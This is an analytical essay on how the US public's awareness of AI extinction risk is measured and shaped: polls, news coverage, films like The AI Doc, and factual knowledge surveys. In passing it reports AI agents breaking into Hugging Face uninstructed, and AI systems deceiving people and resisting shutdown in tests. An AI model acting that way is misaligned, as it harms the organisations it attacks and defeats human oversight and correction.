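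On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it commits the companies to police themselves and has no legal force. News coverage of the accord used the word "superintelligence" in headlines, so more people may now recognize the word in a poll without knowing clearly what it means.

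### Hearing the news and naming the risk

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted slower development and more oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The poll was taken over four days ending on 20 September and had a margin of error of 3 points.

That margin covers only sampling error, and people often overstate how much news they follow. The political scientist Markus Prior found in 2009 that the network news audience implied by Americans' own reports was about three times the measured audience. Some of the 69% may have read Amodei's essay, and others may have said yes because the question made the story sound familiar. The question was also about companies and regulation, which a person can follow closely without thinking about extinction.

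The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that wants the risk to be better known, uses a stricter measure. Since December 2022 it has asked Americans to list, from most to least probable, three events that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". The question doesn't mention AI. Respondents count as aware if they list AI or something similar, including "robots" or "computers" but not "technology". Each survey recruited about 300 adult US residents fluent in English through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research.

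If each group were a random sample, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who named AI and n is 300.

| Survey | Named AI | Margin of error, in points | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 | 4–10% |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 | 8–16% |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 | 11–19% |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 | 19–29% |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 | 29–39% |

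The rise from 7% to 34% is far too large to be sampling error, though the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be. The latest rise was 10 points with a margin of error of about 7, so the true increase could have been anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. It also came before the September news, since the Observatory took that reading by mid-August.

The Observatory cautiously suggests that awareness has been rising faster than in the previous two years. The share of people aware grew by about 0.45 percentage points a month from April 2024 to December 2025, and by about 1.25 points a month after that. But the difference of 0.8 points a month has a margin of error of about 1.1, so a steady rise would also fit the data.

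When Otto reported the December 2025 result for the Observatory, he called the method rough, said that some participants did not take every question seriously, and thought the 24% meant little by itself. The coding rule also mixes having heard of the risk with ranking it highly. Someone who knows the case for extinction by AI well but thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are all likelier counts as unaware, while someone who can't think of a third answer and writes "robots" counts as aware. The result does not show how many people had heard of risks from superintelligence in particular.

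A smaller share of people named AI in an independent British survey. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked 1,452 Prolific participants almost the same open question and weighted the answers to match the adult population. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 15% of the Observatory's American sample that April. The estimates for other answers were 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

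When the polling company YouGov showed Britons a list of possible causes in 2023, about 17% picked AI or robots. Rethink Priorities offers two explanations for the difference. People may not think of AI until someone suggests it, or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. If the second explanation is right, some of the rise since 2022 could come from people feeling less embarrassed. By September 2026, the heads of AI companies were talking about the danger in public, so people no longer had much reason to feel foolish for writing "AI".

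### Did the coverage cause the rise?

The Observatory thinks its latest rise may have come from faster progress in AI and a summer of heavy media attention to "rogue AI". The effect of media attention on which issues people consider important is called agenda-setting. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named it in 1972, after asking undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues of the 1968 presidential election. The voters' ranking of the issues almost exactly matched their ranking by amount of news coverage.

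That match could also have arisen because editors covered what voters already cared about. In the early 1980s, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues tested whether coverage changes what viewers think is important by editing real newscasts. People who watched a week of bulletins with extra stories about weak national defences came to regard defence as more important than did those who watched other versions. The Observatory has run its own experiments with media items about AI, but participants in such experiments have to look at items they might skip at home.

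The timing of the Observatory's readings fits agenda-setting. The share who named AI grew fastest in the four months after ChatGPT appeared and again in 2026, both periods of heavy coverage. But millions of people were also trying new AI products in those periods, so the timing alone doesn't show whether people learned of the danger from the news or from using AI themselves.

De Garis expected the products people owned to make them wonder about smarter machines. If he was right, people who have used assistants for years should name AI more often than people who follow the same news but rarely use one. If coverage matters more, heavy news followers should name AI even if they have never used a chatbot. The Observatory could begin to test this by adding one question about chatbot use and one about news. The answers would be inconclusive, because people who already worry about AI may read more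 about it, and people who like technology use more of it. A better test would give a random half of a panel free access to a good assistant for six months and ask everyone the open question before and after.

Comparing countries might also help. Piper and Pearman found far fewer cautionary lessons in Indian news than in North American news. If de Garis is right, Indians who use chatbots as often as Americans do should name AI just as often, but they should name it less often if news coverage is what matters. Other differences between the two countries would make the result harder to interpret, but nobody seems to have tried even this rough comparison.

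Real incidents are harder to separate from coverage, because hardly anyone experienced the Hugging Face break-in except through the news. If opinion changed afterward, the cause could be the event itself or the amount and tone of the reporting. Economists have studied a similar problem by comparing natural disasters that happened during the Olympic Games, when they got less airtime, with disasters that happened at other times. Researchers could do the same for AI incidents if there were enough of them and someone surveyed the public every week. Five readings in under four years, up to twenty months apart, are too few. They would also miss any rise that faded once coverage declined. Zaller's model would predict such a temporary rise if people answer with whatever they heard recently.

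The sample could have changed too. Prolific participants spend a lot of time online, and many are paid to take part in AI studies, so their awareness may have grown faster than other people's. The Existential Risk Observatory describes no weighting that would correct for a changing mix of participants. But the mix would have to change a lot to explain the latest rise. Suppose half of technology enthusiasts name AI and only a tenth of everyone else does. For the total to rise from 24% to 34% with no one changing their mind, the enthusiasts' share of the sample would have to rise from 35% to 60%.

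Because respondents could give only three answers, more of them may name AI simply because fewer name something else. In the British data, people who voted for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, seemed the most likely to name AI, although its manifesto had not raised the subject. Rethink Priorities suspects that this is because they named climate change less often, which left room for another answer. The same effect could explain changes over time. The first American reading came in December 2022, when Covid was still a recent memory, and as fewer people named pandemics, more could have named AI without anyone becoming more afraid of it. The Observatory has the full lists of answers, so it could check how much of the rise came from people who dropped pandemics.

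Some of the rise very probably came from coverage, since most people had no other way to learn that agents had broken into a company or that an AI researcher had resigned in fear. No one knows how much, but there is reason not to guess too high. The Times and the Wall Street Journal had been printing warnings since long before 2022, and 93% of the Observatory's first sample still did not name AI.

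### Who speaks in the stories

Superintelligence does not exist yet, so journalists who write about it have to rely on people's opinions, and many of those people have something to gain. According to *Disappointment or hype?*, articles are more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool are its developers or sellers. Felix Simon, a researcher who studies AI and the news, says in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. In the same article, Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, says coverage lacks follow-up reporting on whether a product worked and who adopted it. Reporters cannot yet do that for superintelligence, so they cannot check claims that it would or would not obey its makers.

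Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic blames part of the repetitiveness on journalists who all cover whatever is filling their social media feeds. A few prominent people then supply most of the quotations. Roth (2026), in *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, makes a related complaint about coverage of the trial over Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He argues that reporters wrote that the case would shape the future but never asked whose futures were at stake.

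When company heads are the main sources, people hear arguments about how fast to build superintelligence and who should supervise it. They hear less about the Terran position, that nobody should build it at all. Magalhães thinks newspapers have served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who have long called for radical resistance. A reader who has only seen AI presented as inevitable may tell a pollster that she wants more regulation because no one ever presented a ban to her as a serious option.

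Audiences also find warnings from AI developers harder to interpret than warnings from campaigners. Most people discount a seller's praise for his own product and believe him more readily when he says it is dangerous. But saying that AI might end the world also makes it sound very powerful, and strict rules may hurt small competitors more than large ones. Few listeners know enough about the industry to judge well whether an executive such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei is speaking for or against his own interests.

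### The quarrel over exaggeration

Malcolm complained in 2000 that robot takeovers got too much publicity. Critics made the same complaint when ChatGPT came out. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a May 2023 Columbia University study that found extreme utopian and dystopian depictions of AI, and a British analysis that found sensational headlines. Nick Diakopoulos of Northwestern University called the result "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI".

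In September 2026, critics on both the left and the right complained about news coverage of AI risk, but they blamed different groups. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accuses the press of falsely telling people that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. He thinks the technology industry persuaded journalists to say this, but he accepts that careless use of AI could kill people on a large scale. Bonilla sees a media campaign to help the AI industry get the regulation it wants. *The New York Times is grasping at straws*, a conservative opinion column in The Blaze, blames the influence of rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping movements in which many people have worried about AI for years. It compares the Times's tone to that of its reporting on Iraq's alleged weapons of mass destruction.

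These critics make several claims, and the evidence is different for each. At least up to 2024, the content analyses contradict the claim that distant risks crowd out present ones. Diakopoulos himself was one of the three researchers who found that economic harm and malicious use got far more space than safety failures of every kind. Coverage may well have been different in September 2026, but an angry column about two newscasts is too little evidence to establish that.

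Critics also accuse reporters of passing on frightening claims without testing them. The usual reply is that they are reporting what developers themselves say. Warzel argues that when prominent people in AI announce that their product will put most people out of work, a journalist has to ask them about it. Likewise, if a scientist at a leading company puts the chance of extinction above 10%, that is news whether or not he is right, and a newspaper that left it out would be hiding something its readers would want to know.

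The reply justifies quoting Hubinger, but the quotation tells readers only that he said "more than 10%". To judge the number, they would also need to know how he arrived at it, what other researchers think, and why some of them put the chance near zero. A story can leave all of this out even if every quotation in it is accurate.

The Hugging Face break-in is a better example in the press's defense because it does not depend on anyone's forecast. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, and outside investigators later published what they found. Journalists who reported that AI agents had attacked a company nobody told them to attack were not exaggerating. It would have been an exaggeration to say that the agents had become conscious or were about to kill everyone, and Bode is right to object wherever a journalist wrote that. A content analysis of that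 summer's coverage could settle how often journalists did so by comparing each headline with what the investigators reported.

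## Films and documentaries about AI

Most people saw thinking machines in films long before they read about them in the news. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest about the future of AI and robots, half of them before ChatGPT appeared and half after. None studied science or engineering and only 15 liked science fiction, but 50 of the 60 brought it up unprompted. One man said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it.

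People can use a film's plot to talk about AI without believing that anything like it will happen. It is harder to establish whether films also change what people believe, but researchers have two main explanations of how they might.

### Two ways a story can shape belief

The first is cultivation, which the communication researcher George Gerbner proposed in the 1970s. He thought that the more television people watched, the more their picture of the world would resemble the one on television. People who watch police dramas every evening, for example, may come to overestimate their chance of becoming victims of crime. The effect comes from seeing the same kind of story hundreds of times, not from any single episode. Gerbner was interested in television as a whole, but later researchers applied the idea to single genres, because watching cookery programmes, for instance, would not make people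 fear robots.

The second is narrative transportation, or absorption in a story. In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. The more absorbed the readers were, the more they agreed with beliefs the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference. People absorbed in a story have little attention left for questioning what it implies, and they may not notice claims they could dispute.

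In Zaller's terms, cultivation gives people many considerations of one kind, while transportation makes them more likely to accept a message once they have received it. A single gripping film could change some minds in an evening if transportation is right, but it would have almost no effect if cultivation is right, because it adds so little to a lifetime of viewing.

### People who watch science fiction

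In February 2024, researchers surveyed 1,015 American adults through the company Qualtrics about uploading a human mind to a computer and about terraforming (making another planet habitable). Like superintelligence, neither technology exists. Quotas for age, sex, race, education, income and region kept the sample close to the population. Respondents said how often they watched science fiction, on a four-step scale from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. They also said how immersed they felt in it and how closely they followed news about science and technology.

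The table shows how much the answers changed with each step up in viewing or news use, after the researchers adjusted for age, religion, politics and other characteristics. They scored support from 0 to 4 and perceived likelihood from 0 to 3.

| Attitude | Science-fiction viewing, in total | Part that ran through absorption | Following science news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for mind uploading | 0.31 | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.42 |
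| Support for terraforming | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Mind uploading is likely | not significant | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Terraforming is likely | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

A person who watches science fiction nearly every day would therefore score about 0.9 points higher on a five-point scale of support for mind uploading than a similar person who hardly ever does. That difference is noticeable, but it compares the two extremes of viewing. Total television and film viewing had no significant correlation with any of the four attitudes, so any influence on them came from science fiction in particular.

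The researchers split each total into a direct part and a part that ran through absorption:

total = direct + (a × b)

Here a is how much absorption rises with each step up in viewing, and b is how much support rises with each step up in absorption among people who watch equally often. For support for terraforming, b was 0.20 and the product of a and b was 0.15, so a was about 0.7. Nearly the whole association between viewing and support ran through absorption. This is weaker evidence for transportation than it looks, because people who watched less than a few times a month automatically scored zero for absorption. Viewing and absorption would therefore have risen together to some extent even if science fiction had absorbed all its viewers equally.

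As in the nanotechnology surveys, respondents answered only once, so the results cannot show that the films came before the attitudes. Someone who already wants to live on Mars will probably watch a drama about it. A taste for novelty could also draw people to both science fiction and new technology, and adjusting for age or income does not remove that influence.

Regular viewers of science fiction were more in favour of mind uploading, even though some stories about it are frightening, such as an episode of *Black Mirror* in which a man keeps uploaded minds as servants. The results suggest that gloomy films don't necessarily put people off a technology, perhaps because even a frightening story shows it working. Eichmeier, Bao and colleagues, in *Fictional scenarios, real concerns*, found that Americans who paid attention to science fiction differed from others in how they saw both the risks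 and the benefits of editing human genes.

### Experiments with killer robots and a kind one

Political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction lay behind Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They write in Good Authority that they surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 people. Half answered questions about the robot films they had seen and then gave their views on the weapons, while the other half gave their views first. If thinking about *The Terminator* makes people more hostile to such weapons, the first half should have been more opposed.

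Overall, people who answered questions about the films first were not measurably more opposed to autonomous weapons than those who did not. Calling the weapons "killer robots", a phrase campaigners for a ban use to get attention, made no measurable difference either. With about 500 people in each half of the sample, the difference between two percentages has a margin of error of roughly 6 points, so the survey could have missed a small effect. People who had seen a great many of the films were more opposed than others, and more strongly so if they had just answered questions about them. Because the order of the questions was random, the reminder probably did affect these fans. The films may not be why they opposed the weapons to begin with, since how many films people had seen was not randomly assigned.

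When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their opposition, few mentioned science fiction. They gave moral and tactical reasons, and the researchers took this as a sign that the fear is mostly about the weapons themselves. The inference is reasonable but relies a little too much on people's own explanations. People often misjudge where their ideas came from, and many of the Budapest students cited films after denying that films had influenced them.

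Fans of killer-robot films disliked the weapons, whereas science fiction fans in the Qualtrics sample liked mind uploading. The difference may lie in the technologies, since mind uploading is meant to extend life and the weapons are meant to kill more efficiently. Superintelligence could do both, so neither result is much help in predicting whether fans would support or oppose it.

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students in Germany to watch one of two full-length films. *Robot & Frank* is about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with failing memory and the robot that looks after him. The other film, about a man who claims to have built a time machine, had no robots, but viewers found it just as absorbing. Afterwards the students rated how clear an idea they had of robots that care for the elderly, how well such robots fitted their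 principles, and whether they would use one.

On a five-point scale, students who had seen the robot film rated their idea of such robots one point clearer than the other students did. About sixteen days later the difference was still 0.97. The groups' willingness to use a robot differed by only 0.16 points at first and 0.12 later, though with so few students the true initial difference could have been anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.7. Appel and colleagues also report an indirect effect, in which a clearer idea made students feel closer to the robots and so more willing to use them. However, the experiment randomised only the film, so the links from clarity to closeness and from closeness to willingness are correlations.

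The lasting gain in clarity is the most striking result, but the students were rating themselves. They were asked, for example, whether they agreed that they could name several chores a robot might do. Nobody checked whether they could, or whether real robots can do those chores. A viewer may leave a film with a vivid and stable but wrong idea of a machine. For superintelligence, that would raise awareness without improving factual knowledge.

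Stories may also affect what people think is acceptable in politics. In three experiments, Calvert Jones and Celia Paris found that dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Conventional wisdom had led them to expect that it might make people cynical, but it didn't reduce trust in government or confidence that citizens can make a difference. Dystopias of this kind are usually about human tyrants, so the result may not apply to stories about machines, but it is uncomfortable given de Garis's prediction of a war between Cosmists and Terrans.

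### From de Garis on television to The AI Doc

De Garis appeared on television well before AI companies were widely known. The BBC included him in *Human V2.0*, a 2006 programme in its science series *Horizon*, and he appeared in the independent documentary *Building Gods* the same year. *Transcendent Man* (2009) is a portrait of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to merging with machines, and it also presents de Garis's darker view of the future. In 2018 Elon Musk paid to let anyone stream Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* free for a weekend.

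*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* had far better access to the people building AI. It was directed by Charlie Tyrell and Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, and opened at Sundance in January 2026 and in American cinemas on 27 March. Roher's partner was pregnant when he began the film, and Screen Anarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026) traces it to his anxiety about becoming a father. He asks his interviewees what AI is, what it will do and whether this is a good time to have a child.

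More than 40 people appear in *The AI Doc*, according to an Associated Press report relayed in LiFO's *Το The AI Doc βγαίνει στις αίθουσες και βάζει τους ισχυρότερους ανθρώπους*. They include the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg declined interview requests. The film also features Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who expects technology to bring abundance. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* also names the journalist Karen Hao and the researcher Emily Bender, both critics of the industry.

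Roher presents the pessimists first. According to Common Sense Media, which reviews films for parents, they believe a superintelligent AI would have no use for humans and would soon cause our extinction. One interviewee compares us to ants, which people mostly leave alone but destroy by the colony when they want to build a road. Roher then turns to the optimists, who tell him there has never been a better time to be born.

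### Does it inform or confuse?

Critics mostly liked *The AI Doc*, and 49 of the 56 reviews counted on its Apple TV page were favourable. They disagreed about whether viewers would learn from it. According to LiFO, the New York Times found it more confusing than clarifying, while Variety found it frightening but necessary. Engadget's reviewer thought it added nothing new and recommended Hao's book instead, but a Fox News columnist praised it as a crash course.

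Reviewers disagree partly because they have different viewers in mind. In *The AI Doc*, a review for Big Picture Big Sound, Shave expected the film to grip people who follow AI casually and to have well-informed viewers "nodding along more than sitting up straight". Professional critics of technology are a bad guide to what a newcomer would take from it. Upworthy's *'The AI Doc' documentary on Netflix is horrifying, hopeful, and beautifully human* is a better guide, though only an anecdote. Its writer had been avoiding the subject and usually prefers Jane Austen adaptations, but she clicked on the film because a clip showed experts struggling to say what AI was. Afterwards she could explain why rival companies that distrust each other might neglect safety, and why the optimists expect better medicine and education. That is a respectable result for one evening on the third of the five tests,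 the grasp of reasons on both sides.

A film can leave viewers confused and still inform them. If experts disagree about whether superintelligence would be safe, a viewer who was sure of the answer before the film and unsure afterwards may understand the matter better. But the film has failed if she can no longer tell what the experts disagree about or what AI can already do.

The film's balance is also limited because Yudkowsky and Diamandis, who expect opposite things from superintelligence, both take it seriously as something people may soon build. Sceptics such as Bender question that premise. In *Could AI Make This Documentary?*, Bui compares the film with Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, also shown at Sundance in 2026. Veatch's film relies more on philosophers, historians and cultural critics, and traces the idea of artificial intelligence back to eugenics. Bui, a self-described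 sceptic, expected other sceptics to leave both films with their views largely unchanged.

### Who saw it

In its two weeks in cinemas, the film took $1,271,825 at 786 locations, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* page, and about half of that came in the first weekend. At an assumed $12 a ticket, it sold

1,271,825 / 12 ≈ 106,000 tickets.

The United States has about 270 million adults, so at most 0.04% of them, or one in 2,500, saw the film in a cinema. The assumed ticket price makes little difference to this estimate, which would be 0.05% at $9 a ticket and 0.03% at $15. A national poll of 1,000 adults would include, on average, fewer than 0.5 people who had bought a ticket.

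Documentaries rarely do much better. *Melania*, about the president's wife, took $7 million in its first weekend in early 2026. Fortune (2026) called this the best opening for a documentary in 14 years, excluding concert films. By the same arithmetic, about 0.2% of adults saw it that weekend.

The latest 10-point rise in awareness found by the Existential Risk Observatory would be about 27 million people if it applied to the whole adult population, or about 250 times the number of tickets sold. The cinema audience can't have produced that rise directly, though people may have rented the film from mid-April or seen its directors on television.

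The audience at home could be much larger. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaigning non-profit, announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) on 15 September that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see the film. That figure includes everyone with access to the film, whether or not they watched it. Three of the Center's founders appear in the film, and the Center wants viewers to share it with five people and help create "massive public pressure". The Center's *The AI Doc* page offers a discussion guide and a movement to join. If a viewer's opinions change after a group screening, the cause could therefore be the discussion, the company or the request to act, rather than the film itself.

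Measuring how *The AI Doc* (2026) affects opinion would take a pre-post design, which asks people the same question before and after they watch, and a control group that watches something else. The control group matters a great deal in 2026. Roher told Democracy Now! in October that he was "really scared", but he had spent three years making the film and then watched a summer of AI incidents. His fear could have come from either. The same uncertainty applies, on a smaller scale, to viewers who see the film on Netflix in September.

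### A nuclear war and an ice age

Two earlier films about catastrophe had much larger audiences, and researchers questioned viewers of both. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* on ABC on 20 November 1983, nearly a thousand times the number of tickets *The AI Doc* sold. *The Day After* shows a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the slow deaths of survivors nearby. Both supporters and opponents of President Reagan's arms policy expected it to turn the public against him.

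William Adams and his colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans by telephone just before and after the broadcast of *The Day After* and found hardly any change in their opinions about nuclear weapons and defence. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after the film and found some effect on how much they thought and worried about nuclear war, but much less on the policies they favoured. Because the polls were taken within days of the broadcast, they rule out the sudden change that both sides had predicted, though not a slow one.

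The audience was so large that this result is hard to explain away. The most likely reason is that Americans had been hearing about nuclear war for almost forty years. They already knew that it would be horrible and had views on how to prevent it. A supporter of Reagan could watch Kansas City burn and conclude that the country needed more missiles to deter an attack. The film may have had more effect on Reagan than on the other 100 million viewers. He saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed".

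*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) is a better comparison for AI in one respect, because many viewers knew little about its subject. In the film, climate change shuts down an ocean current and brings on an ice age within days, far faster than any scientist thought possible. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans a few weeks after its release and estimated that about a tenth of adults had seen it in cinemas. Viewers were more worried about climate change and more inclined to act than people who had not seen it, even after he adjusted for politics and other differences, but national opinion barely moved. If a film makes a tenth of the population 10 percentage points more likely to worry, the national figure rises by only one point, which is too small a change for an ordinary poll to detect.

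In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned cinema-goers before and after the film. Viewers came out more concerned about climate change and about radioactive waste, which the film does not mention. But they had trouble separating the science from the drama, and they thought extreme events from climate change were less likely than they had before. When the researchers held discussion groups about a month later, the extra concern seemed to have faded and most participants regarded the film as entertainment.

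The British result suggests that a film about superintelligence could make people more anxious yet lower their estimate of the danger, if they decide that the danger is fictional. Such a film could change more minds than *The Day After* did, because fewer people have settled views on superintelligence, but for the same reason the new views would be less firmly held.

### The complaint about Terminator

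The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wonders whether people would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made *The Terminator*. Young and Carpenter's experiment suggests that most would. But fiction can still give people a false picture of AI even if it doesn't make them more afraid.

In *The Terminator*, a military computer network turns on humanity and sends out machines in human form to hunt the survivors, who organise and fight back. The serious argument that AI could cause human extinction doesn't depend on any of this. In the comparison with ants, the road builders have no grudge against the ants, and the ants don't fight back. A screenwriter needs a villain and a contest that people might win, but a machine that greatly surpassed us could wipe us out without malice, and we might have no chance to resist. Someone who learned about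 the risk from films could reject it for good reasons, such as that computers don't hate anyone, without ever having considered the actual argument.

Only two of the 60 Budapest students regarded science fiction as highly realistic, and only six as entirely unrealistic. The rest typically thought that it contained some truth, greatly exaggerated. They tended to think the disasters it depicts were 100 to 200 years away. A few had reacted against the films and become more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter note that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film, much as the British viewers did with the weather.

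Nobody can observe a superintelligence, so people have to imagine one, and most people imagine things through stories. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) have turned this kind of imagining into a method, which they call "science fiction science". Experimenters simulate a future technology, assign participants to different versions of it and measure what they think and do. The method is limited for superintelligence because experimenters can't simulate a mind far cleverer than their own. They could still simulate life around one, for instance by having participants live for a week under rules that a machine sets without explanation.

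The interviews support only half of this reply. When Vicsek and Pinter asked for a terrible future, the students easily described uprisings and machine dictatorships, and about a third just named a film and expected the interviewer to understand. When asked for a wonderful future, they mostly described better healthcare, smart homes and robots that do the dishes. Those who had used tools like ChatGPT drew more on their own experience, but the good futures they described were still much like the present, with less housework. Almost nothing in the interviews suggests that the students could have explained why anyone would be a Cosmist.

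Films seem to affect what people can imagine about AI more than what they believe about it. They contain many more images that support warnings about AI's dangers than images that support the other side, but they illustrate those warnings with a plot instead of making the argument for them. A researcher could test how much this matters by showing *The Terminator* to a random half of a sample and *The AI Doc* to the other half, then asking everyone to explain how a machine might wipe out humanity without hating people.

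## What the public knows about AI

Almost all Americans have heard of AI, and about half use chatbots. Nearly half say they know a good amount or a great deal about AI, but only 28% could pick out what a chatbot does when it answers a question. Reports on polls often call any of these measures "awareness" or "familiarity", although a person can do well on one and badly on another.

### Hearing of AI, using it and claiming to know about it

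The share of Americans who have heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in February 2026, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Another 48% had heard a little and 3% nothing at all. Because nearly everyone has now heard of AI, pollsters can no longer use this measure to tell who is informed.

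Recognition of particular products varies more. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 1,690 adults ticked the names they had heard of on a list. ChatGPT got 90%, Google Gemini 83%, Claude and Grok 51% each, and the Chinese model DeepSeek 31%. Some people tick a name because it sounds familiar, and the list had no invented product to measure how often this happened. Recognizing a name also doesn't mean following the news about it. When asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic, which makes Claude, to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

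Estimates of how many people use AI vary widely with what pollsters ask about. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults use chatbots, about half of them daily. In Verasight's survey, 24% said they never use "AI tools", which suggests that about three-quarters of the population do. "AI tools" is a broader term than "chatbots" and may cover the AI summaries above search results. In the Pew sample, 60% read those summaries, and some of those readers may never have opened ChatGPT.

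In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, 14% said they knew a great deal about AI, 31% a good amount, 34% just some and 19% hardly anything. Among the youngest adults, born in 1997 or later, 22% said they knew a great deal, compared with 6% of baby boomers. Such ratings are hard to interpret because people judge themselves against their own idea of how much there is to know.

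### What people get right and wrong

The Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults factual questions about AI in August 2025 and released the data. In *How do people think AI works?*, the education researcher Mishra (2026) reanalyzed the answers.

| Question | Right answer | Share who chose it | Most popular wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
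| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions in text | 86% | Play video games or control robots (5% each) |
| How does AI learn to write? | By reading huge amounts of text | 39% | Programmers wrote rules (33%) |
| What does it do when it answers? | Guesses which words come next | 28% | Looks up the answer in a database (45%) |
| What is a hallucination? | The AI makes something up | 51% | It creates images in its mind (21%) |

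The question about how chatbots answer had four options, so random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Given the margin of error of 3.2 points, 28% is no better than chance. But people weren't guessing at random, because they chose the database nearly twice as often as chance would predict. Many of them probably think of a chatbot as a search engine. The confusion is understandable, since many chatbots can now search the web before they reply, but the program still composes the reply instead of retrieving it.

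Regular users did no better than anyone else on that question (27% were right), though they did better on how AI learns. Using a chatbot does not seem to teach people how it works, or how later systems might work. This is some evidence against de Garis's expectation that using their own machines would start people thinking about smarter ones.

More than half the public probably knows that AI can make things up, although Mishra concludes from the last question that half doesn't. That question tested whether people knew a piece of jargon. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, put the same point in plain words to 2,519 adults in October 2025. Only 47% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", but 74% agreed that even a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong. Some people's tendency to agree with whatever a pollster reads out can't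 explain the whole result, because 68% disagreed with the statement that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for much tighter control of advanced AI, published a longer quiz. For Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 2,000 adults said whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, would get it within some number of years, or never would. The pollsters rated 24% as high scorers, with 12 or more right answers, 61% as moderate and 15% as low. They called the public's knowledge "broad, but not deep". Most people knew that AI can recommend films and can't feel genuine emotions. Just under half knew whether it can deceive humans, and fewer knew whether it can take steps to avoid being shut down.

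The last two abilities, deceiving people and resisting shutdown, matter most for superintelligence, and their correct answers are also the most debatable. AI systems have done both in tests, but someone who knows exactly what happened could still answer "not yet" because they don't think a staged test counts.

### "Only what humans tell them to do"

Eom and colleagues also asked people what they believe generative AI, which produces text, images or music, can do. Of their respondents, 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that such systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", 33.3% disagreed and 25.2% took neither side. All of them had earlier read, in a description of AI, that some of it works without human supervision.

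It's hard to say how many of the 41.5% were wrong, because they may have meant different things. Anyone who meant that a chatbot waits for someone to type a request was right. But AI sometimes departed from its instructions even in 2025, so anyone who meant that it never does was mistaken, and the Hugging Face break-in the following summer made that mistake much easier to see.

People who hold the stronger belief have little reason to fear losing control of a superintelligence, though they may well fear whoever gives it orders. Yet in a June 2026 Verasight poll, 85% were at least somewhat concerned about AI acting in ways that humans can no longer control or shut down. If the two samples are comparable, at least a quarter of the public would give both answers. These people may be contradicting themselves, or they may think that today's AI follows instructions but later AI might not. The second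 view is reasonable, and de Garis held something like it.

### What people think the words mean

Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports a June 2018 survey of what Americans understood by the main technical terms. The survey assigned each of 2,000 adults one of four terms ("artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and asked which of ten products used it. All ten used AI or machine learning.

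Of those given the term "artificial intelligence", 64% picked social robots, 63% virtual assistants and 56% driverless cars. But most did not pick Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon. People seem to have thought of AI as something that moves or talks. Zhang and Dafoe offer another explanation, that people stop calling a thing AI once it becomes commonplace. Some respondents were also careless, since only 68% of those given "robotics" picked industrial robots.

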